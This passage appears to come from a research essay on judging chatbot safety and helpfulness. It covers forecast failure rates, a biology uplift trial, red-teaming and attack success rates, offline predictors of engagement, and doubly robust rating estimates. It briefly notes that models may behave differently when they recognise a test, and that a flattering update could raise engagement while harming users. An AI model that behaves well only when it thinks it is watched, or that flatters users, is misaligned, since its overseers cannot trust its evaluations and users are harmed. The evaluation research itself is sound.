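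Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may prefer to use temporary chats or withhold their data. Researchers outside the company can't get the private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

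OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts before release. It estimated that a grader would find a violation of its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000. But OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much for the figures to be comparable.

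Another advantage of real conversations is that they look less like tests. Models may act differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior on artificial prompts may not carry over to deployment. Williams and colleagues had an AI detector guess whether conversations were tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test, but labeled only about 5% of the real conversations, and about the same share of the simulated ones, as tests. This shows that traditional tests are easy to spot, but not how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior.

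### Whether harm would follow

A harmful response adds to the harm in the world only if it makes the bad outcome more likely than it was already:

added harm = failures × (chance of harm with the response − chance of harm without it)

A chatbot user can send a threatening message as soon as they get it, and could have written one themselves, but they still have to carry out any instructions they get for dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

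The trial took place at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates how AI affects biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were turned off, so the trial roughly simulated those safeguards failing every time.

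The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference close to statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

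So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems fair.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. A rater who reads such an answer without trying it in a laboratory is in a similar position to the participants who never had AI but imagined it would be useful.

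### What experts expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came out. The table gives the median forecast of how many participants would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
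|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 novices with AI, but only four succeeded. The forecast of AI's relative effect is harder to reject, because the overall medians imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial's margin of error includes effects of that size. The virologists were furthest off about how many people would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would raise the rate by a third, which is close to the researchers' pooled estimate. With only 17 virologists, this match could easily be luck.

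Experts have made the opposite mistake about AI's test scores, which they underestimated. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median forecast was after 2030, but the researchers found that AI had already done it. According to a piece written for the AI evaluator METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties.

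So experts underestimated how well AI would answer questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which novices often can't do. Raters who judge harm by how expert a response looks could also overestimate how much it would help a novice.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their answer. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, they raised the median to 0.7%, a little more than double the original figure, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. No outcome has yet tested these judgments.

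The trial's result applies to mid-2025 models, novices and a fixed set of tasks. Participants received their materials and a working laboratory, which a person acting alone would have to obtain. They had only a four-hour introduction to using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Later models, more practiced users or people with some training in biology could benefit more from the same kind of help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also doesn't apply to harms that take no skill, such as sending a threat.

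### Showing that a failure is possible

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it is meant to show that a failure can happen, and that much of this criticism judges it by a different purpose. One convincing example, however unusual the prompt or tester, disproves the claim that a model's safeguards always work. The developer can then fix the problem without knowing how many users would have run into it. OpenAI says that when someone reports a way around GPT-5.6's safeguards, the company reproduces it, adds protection and tests again.

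Current frequencies are also unreliable for forecasting when users are hostile, because those users learn from one another. In the earlier example, one conversation in a million asked for a threat and the model failed in 40% of them, giving 40 failures in 100 million conversations. If somebody published a reliable method and the frequency rose to one in a thousand, there would be 40,000 failures. A forecast from last month's conversations would miss this increase, while a red-teamer might have found the method before the public did.

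Red-teaming is also better suited to very rare disasters, which even a simulation of a million conversations could easily miss. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping traditional tests for these and using simulations to estimate the rates of more common problems.

This defense works better for a report that describes a particular failure than for a percentage. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, and readers will use such figures to compare models. If the rate on a fixed set of prompts falls from 40% to 20%, the new model resists those prompts better. But it may not fail less often in deployment, where the failure rate depends on what users ask, and it may be no harder to attack, depending on what hostile users try next.

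The defense also doesn't apply to a test that finds no failures. Anthropic's crowd workers made nearly 39,000 attempts and still missed kinds of failure that its own staff found, so finding none may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places.

Even a single example depends on a correct harm rating. For requests about weapons, Wan and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave the requested steps, even if the steps would not work. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model will comply with a dangerous request. But to show that the model can help someone build a weapon, someone with the right expertise has to check that the instructions are correct.

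## Checking and correcting judgments against live outcomes

After a live experiment, a developer can easily find a score that would have predicted the result. To show that raters can predict deployment outcomes, the developer has to record the raters' forecasts before seeing the outcomes and then count how many were right.

### The frozen-forecast test

The developer first locks in every part of the prediction method. For human raters, that means the rater pool, the instructions, the prompts, and the rule for turning labels into a forecast. Under one such rule, the developer might forecast a gain if the confidence interval for the new version's win rate is entirely above 50%, forecast a loss if it is entirely below, and make no forecast otherwise. For each new version, the developer applies the rule and saves the forecast before running the live experiment. The live result is clear if its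 confidence interval excludes zero.

| Forecast | Live gain | Live loss | Live result unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Correct | Wrong direction | False alarm |
| Loss | Wrong direction | Correct | False alarm |
| No call | Missed | Missed | Not counted |

Two percentages summarize the counts. Precision is the share of calls that were correct, and recall is the share of clear live results that the predictor called correctly. F1 combines them:

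F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (all calls + all clear live results)

Suppose 10 of 20 live results are clear, and the predictor makes eight calls, six of them correct. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 12/18, or 67%. F1 penalizes a wrong-direction call no more than a false alarm, but acting on a wrong-direction call would do more damage, so the developer should report those calls separately.

F1 does not count correct predictions that a change will make no clear difference. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts on 318 past website experiments, does count them. A predictor that always answered "inconclusive" would score 21% on it, because 68 of the experiments had no clear winner. Any score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a simple rule like this one.

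*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) shows why a prediction rule has to be fixed before it is tested on new data. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of website test results. When all the votes from its AI judge agreed, the judge's calls matched past results with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35. The company then fixed this unanimity rule and applied it to tests it had set aside, where agreement on the 33 resulting calls was −0.10. That sample is too small to prove the rule useless, but the earlier figure clearly can't be relied on by itself.

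### Meta's audit of offline predictors

The largest published test of this kind is *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, in which Meta researchers tried to predict engagement with a conversational assistant. They compared forecasts with live results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. Of these, 286 include data from the predictor's development, so the main evidence comes from two later batches, one of 90 pairs from five experiments and the other of 113 pairs from eight.

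The predictor starts with a classifier trained on logged conversations to estimate whether a user will return for a new session within six hours. Each candidate version writes a reply in the same 4,832 conversations, and the classifier scores the replies. A formula then converts the difference in average score between two versions into a predicted change in engagement over several days. The formula uses four features, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

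The researchers ask three questions about any such predictor:

- Does the behavior it learned from represent the outcome that the company cares about?
- Does its score respond to real differences between candidate versions?
- Do the test conversations and the final formula preserve the differences that appear among live users?

The questions come in this order because a better formula can't fix a score trained on the wrong behavior. The same questions apply to human raters, whose labels may be consistent and still measure the wrong behavior. Meta's audit tested only the process as a whole, so it can't show that each step is sound.

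The table gives the results for the last 113 pairs. The raw score is the classifier's output before the formula adjusts it.

| Pairs | Predictor | Calls | Clear live results | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw score | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Calibrated | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 from different tiers | Raw score | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
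| 35 from different tiers | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 from the same tier | Raw score | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 from the same tier | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from pairs in different tiers, where the raw score almost always pointed the wrong way. The same had happened in the batch of 90, where the raw score was wrong on all 22 such pairs. Those 22 scores were unusually high, and the few similarly high scores in the earlier data had also mostly pointed the wrong way. The tier feature alone gave the right direction for all 22 pairs, so the 97.1% is weak evidence that scoring the replies helped.

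Within a tier, calibration raised F1 by only 3.7 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so they don't consider it established. This matters because Meta uses the predictor mainly to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. Across both later batches, the calibrated predictor made 54 same-tier calls, and clear live results confirmed 25 of them and contradicted none. The predictor can therefore help decide what to test first, but it can't replace the live test.

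Two other details weaken the headline figure. If every experiment counts equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains, F1 falls to 63.0% for the calibrated predictor and 16.0% for the raw score. Although the forecasts came before the experiments, the researchers chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after the results came in. OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates were stricter in this respect because Williams and colleagues had also publicly registered their scoring rules.

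### Human raters have not had this test

Meta's predictor, which learned from users' behavior, reached an F1 of 72.4% on 157 pairs. The five other evaluators were AI judges and rule-based checkers, and the best of them reached 46.7%. Because all the evaluators were automated, the audit doesn't show whether human raters would have done better or worse.

A company could test whether rater judgments predict live outcomes by adding raters as another predictor. Raters who don't know the outcomes could judge versions from past experiments. At $1 per label, 500 labels for each of 113 pairs would cost $56,500. With 500 labels per pair, a win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the ratings would predict a winner only when one version won at least 54.4% of comparisons, and many small updates would fall short of that.

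The closest test with people used websites. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience to pick the winning page in each of 50 past experiments. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.53 after correcting for chance). Because they made the same mistakes, the 15 experts provided about as much information as two independent experts.

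The choice of tests may have made the experts look worse than they are. The new page won in 76% of the company's full collection, but in only half of these 50 tests. If the experts shared a habit of picking the page that looked improved, they would agree with one another and score 50% here, but do much better on the full collection. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement among experts as a forecast, but it is weak evidence of how well raters can judge chatbot replies.

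### Doubly robust estimation

If a developer's ratings come from the wrong mix of people and conversations, simple reweighting can correct the mix, but only if the weights are right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adds a second safeguard by predicting the missing ratings.

The method needs a sample of human ratings, with details of who gave each one and what they rated. It also needs an unrated sample of the people and content expected in deployment. An AI model then rates the content in both samples while playing a person with each rater's characteristics. These "persona" ratings can help predict human ratings even if they are poor substitutes for them.

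From these inputs, the developer builds two models. The first predicts the rating, m, that a given person would give to a given piece of content. The second produces a weight, w, which is larger for combinations of people and content that are more common in deployment than among the ratings. The weight also rises when raters often abandon that kind of item, so that the ratings they do finish stand in for the missing ones. Unfinished ratings get a weight of zero. If y is the actual rating, then

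estimate = average of m in the deployment sample + average of w × (y − m) in the rated sample

The first term is the predicted average rating in deployment. The second term measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings and corrects for the difference.

For example, suppose 20% of the rated conversations are long, compared with half of those in deployment. People give short conversations 8 out of 10 and long ones 4, so the true average in deployment is 6, but the raw ratings average 7.2. The right weight for long conversations is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The first model in the table correctly predicts 8 for every short conversation, so only its predictions for long ones need correcting.

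| What is right | Predicted rating, long | Weight, long | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 4 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Weights only | 6 | 2.5 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| Neither | 6 | 1.5 | 7.0 | −0.6 | 6.4 |

In the third row, the correction is 0.2 × 2.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.0, which exactly cancels the error in the predictions. The method is called doubly robust because one good model is enough. When both models are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. Here it is 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4, and halving either model's error would halve it. The estimate can therefore be good when both models are slightly wrong, but it may be no better than the raw average when both are bad.

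Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data adapted from PRISM and DICES, with simulated differences between the rated sample and deployment. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 93% of the time on PRISM and 86% on DICES, compared with 66% and 40% for the best competing method that ignored the sampling differences. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in the PRISM test, so the DICES result is more relevant.

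The method rests on two assumptions that are hard to meet. One is that the rated sample includes some of everything found in deployment. This can fail badly if a developer tries to reuse ratings of an old model's responses by weighting them by how likely the new model is to write each response. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a whole response. If the new model is 1% less likely to choose each of 500 tokens, it is about 150 times less likely to write the response. A few ratings then get enormous weights. Generating fresh responses with the new model and scoring them is usually simpler. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), that approach ranked pairs of models correctly 94.4% of the time, and a doubly robust version that also used old responses did no better (94.1%).

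The other assumption, which simple reweighting also makes, is that raters judge as users with the same recorded characteristics would. If they don't, both models will learn how raters judge, and the estimate will describe raters rather than users, however precise it is.

### What each remedy fixes

Other remedies change how the developer collects judgments or outcomes. They address different errors, so a developer should find out which error is causing the trouble before choosing one.

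| Remedy | Error it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Random or unstable labels | 5% more labels if 5% of items repeat | Mistakes that raters make consistently |
| Request owners as raters | Ignorance of what the request was for | Recruitment and data protection | Approval of bad answers |
| Prompts from real use | Test prompts unlike those in deployment | Filtering and data protection | Raters who misjudge what users want |
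| Longer trials | First impressions that fade | Weeks of live traffic | Harm that doesn't change behavior |
| Periodic recalibration | A changing link between score and outcome | New trusted outcomes each time | Scores that carry no information |

Repeating questions takes less work than other ways of checking annotators' consistency. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated only five questions and found that annotators gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time. Five questions are too few to assess any one annotator, but they give a rough estimate of the group's consistency.

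Request owners cost more to recruit than outside raters, but their pay isn't necessarily much higher. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid people $14 an hour for about half an hour of judging answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. For the 87 people whose data the researchers kept, that comes to roughly 75 cents per usable judgment before fees. Each pair contained one answer that drew on the participant's personal information and one that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%. AI judges favored personalized answers much more often, even with access to the same information. The study had no outside human raters, so it can't show whether they would also have overestimated participants' preference for personalized answers.

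With prompts from real use, the choice of conversations matters as well as their number. Meta's researchers had an AI model pick moments where the next reply could make a large difference to the user. With 100 such conversations, the raw score had an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random ones. The advantage shrank as the sets grew. Letting a simulated user continue each conversation also seemed to help, but on a broader set of experiments that gain could have been due to chance. Selecting important moments makes versions easier to tell apart, but the selected conversations no longer show how often a problem occurs.

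A trial has to be extended by much more than a few days to reveal a different kind of effect. In Meta's data, no result that was clear after both three days and seven changed direction between them. *SkillChain* (2026), which tested a shopping assistant, followed users for a week after its one-week experiment so that people who joined late also had seven days to return. The new version raised the seven-day return rate by 1.61 percentage points. Human annotators also liked the new version's practical help much better, although an AI judge's scores for it had barely improved. The agreement between annotators and the return rate is encouraging, but it comes from a single release. Two weeks is also too short to show whether users tire of a chatbot's style or regret its advice.

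Recalibration is necessary because labels go out of date, as Meta's did for its chat characters. Landesberg and Narayan propose checking the calibrated score against a small sample of trusted outcomes for every new model or period. If the score is too high or too low on average, the developer either recalibrates it or stops reporting absolute results. In their test, this check revealed that the calibrated score had overrated a deliberately unhelpful model. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time at one-fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test shows that a cheap AI judge can approximate an expensive one but doesn't show whether either can predict what happens to users.

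Calibration also can't add information that a score lacks. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that calibration cut a cheap AI judge's error on helpfulness by 19%, but it couldn't help with verbosity because the judge's scores carried almost no information about it.

A developer that filters candidates with any of these methods should also test a few randomly chosen rejects in a live experiment, to estimate how many good versions it is discarding.

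### Privacy

The remedies that bring judgments closer to real use also require more personal data. Meta built its test set from logged conversations, removed duplicates and low-quality material, masked the experiments' identities, and published no conversation text. These steps protect people's privacy from readers of the paper, but they don't stop anyone inside the company from reading the conversations. Paid raters would have to read the conversations to score them, but an automated classifier can do it without a person seeing them.

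Request owners avoid part of this problem because they know what they wrote. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants extracted a profile and recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and could edit the profile. The researchers didn't upload full conversation histories and told participants to leave out sensitive information.

These precautions are sensible, but they change the sample. Removing every question about health, money or family leaves only the requests that matter least. A user also can't consent for the other people mentioned in a conversation. The user who missed the wedding may be happy to let researchers read about the quarrel, but the sister hasn't agreed to it. A developer could ask for permission one conversation at a time, store the text briefly, and keep only the judgment. The developer would still know little about people who refuse, and should say so when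 reporting results.

### Harm that engagement hides

Calibration makes a score better at predicting whatever outcome the developer chose. If that outcome is engagement, a perfectly calibrated score will be higher for a version that keeps people coming back, even if that version harms them.

Suppose 50% of users return to version A of a chatbot within a week, and 3% have a serious regret about its advice. For version B, the figures are 52% and 6%. A predictor calibrated to engagement should score B higher. Adjusting the formula can't reveal the regrets, because the data used to fit it doesn't include them.

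Engagement metrics can register harm as success. A user who sends the sister a badly worded apology on the chatbot's advice may return within the hour to ask how to handle her furious reply. Meta's classifier would treat that as a return, just like a visit from someone who found the first answer useful. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against using their predictor as a measure of welfare or as a reason to launch.

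A strong correlation between engagement and welfare in past data doesn't guarantee that an update that raises engagement will also raise welfare. Useful answers may raise both, so the two can rise together across many ordinary updates. But an update that adds flattery could raise engagement while lowering welfare. Landesberg and Narayan call this general problem the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a stand-in measure that correlates with the goal but damages the goal itself.

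To correct for harm, a developer has to measure it separately. A survey of a random sample of users weeks later would reveal some regrets, and qualified people could check conversations for mistakes that users wouldn't notice. The developer could then calibrate a second score to those findings and reject any version that increases harm, even if it also increases engagement. In the example, reliably distinguishing 3% from 6% would take about 750 survey answers per version, compared with the roughly 10,000 users per version needed to detect the difference in returns.
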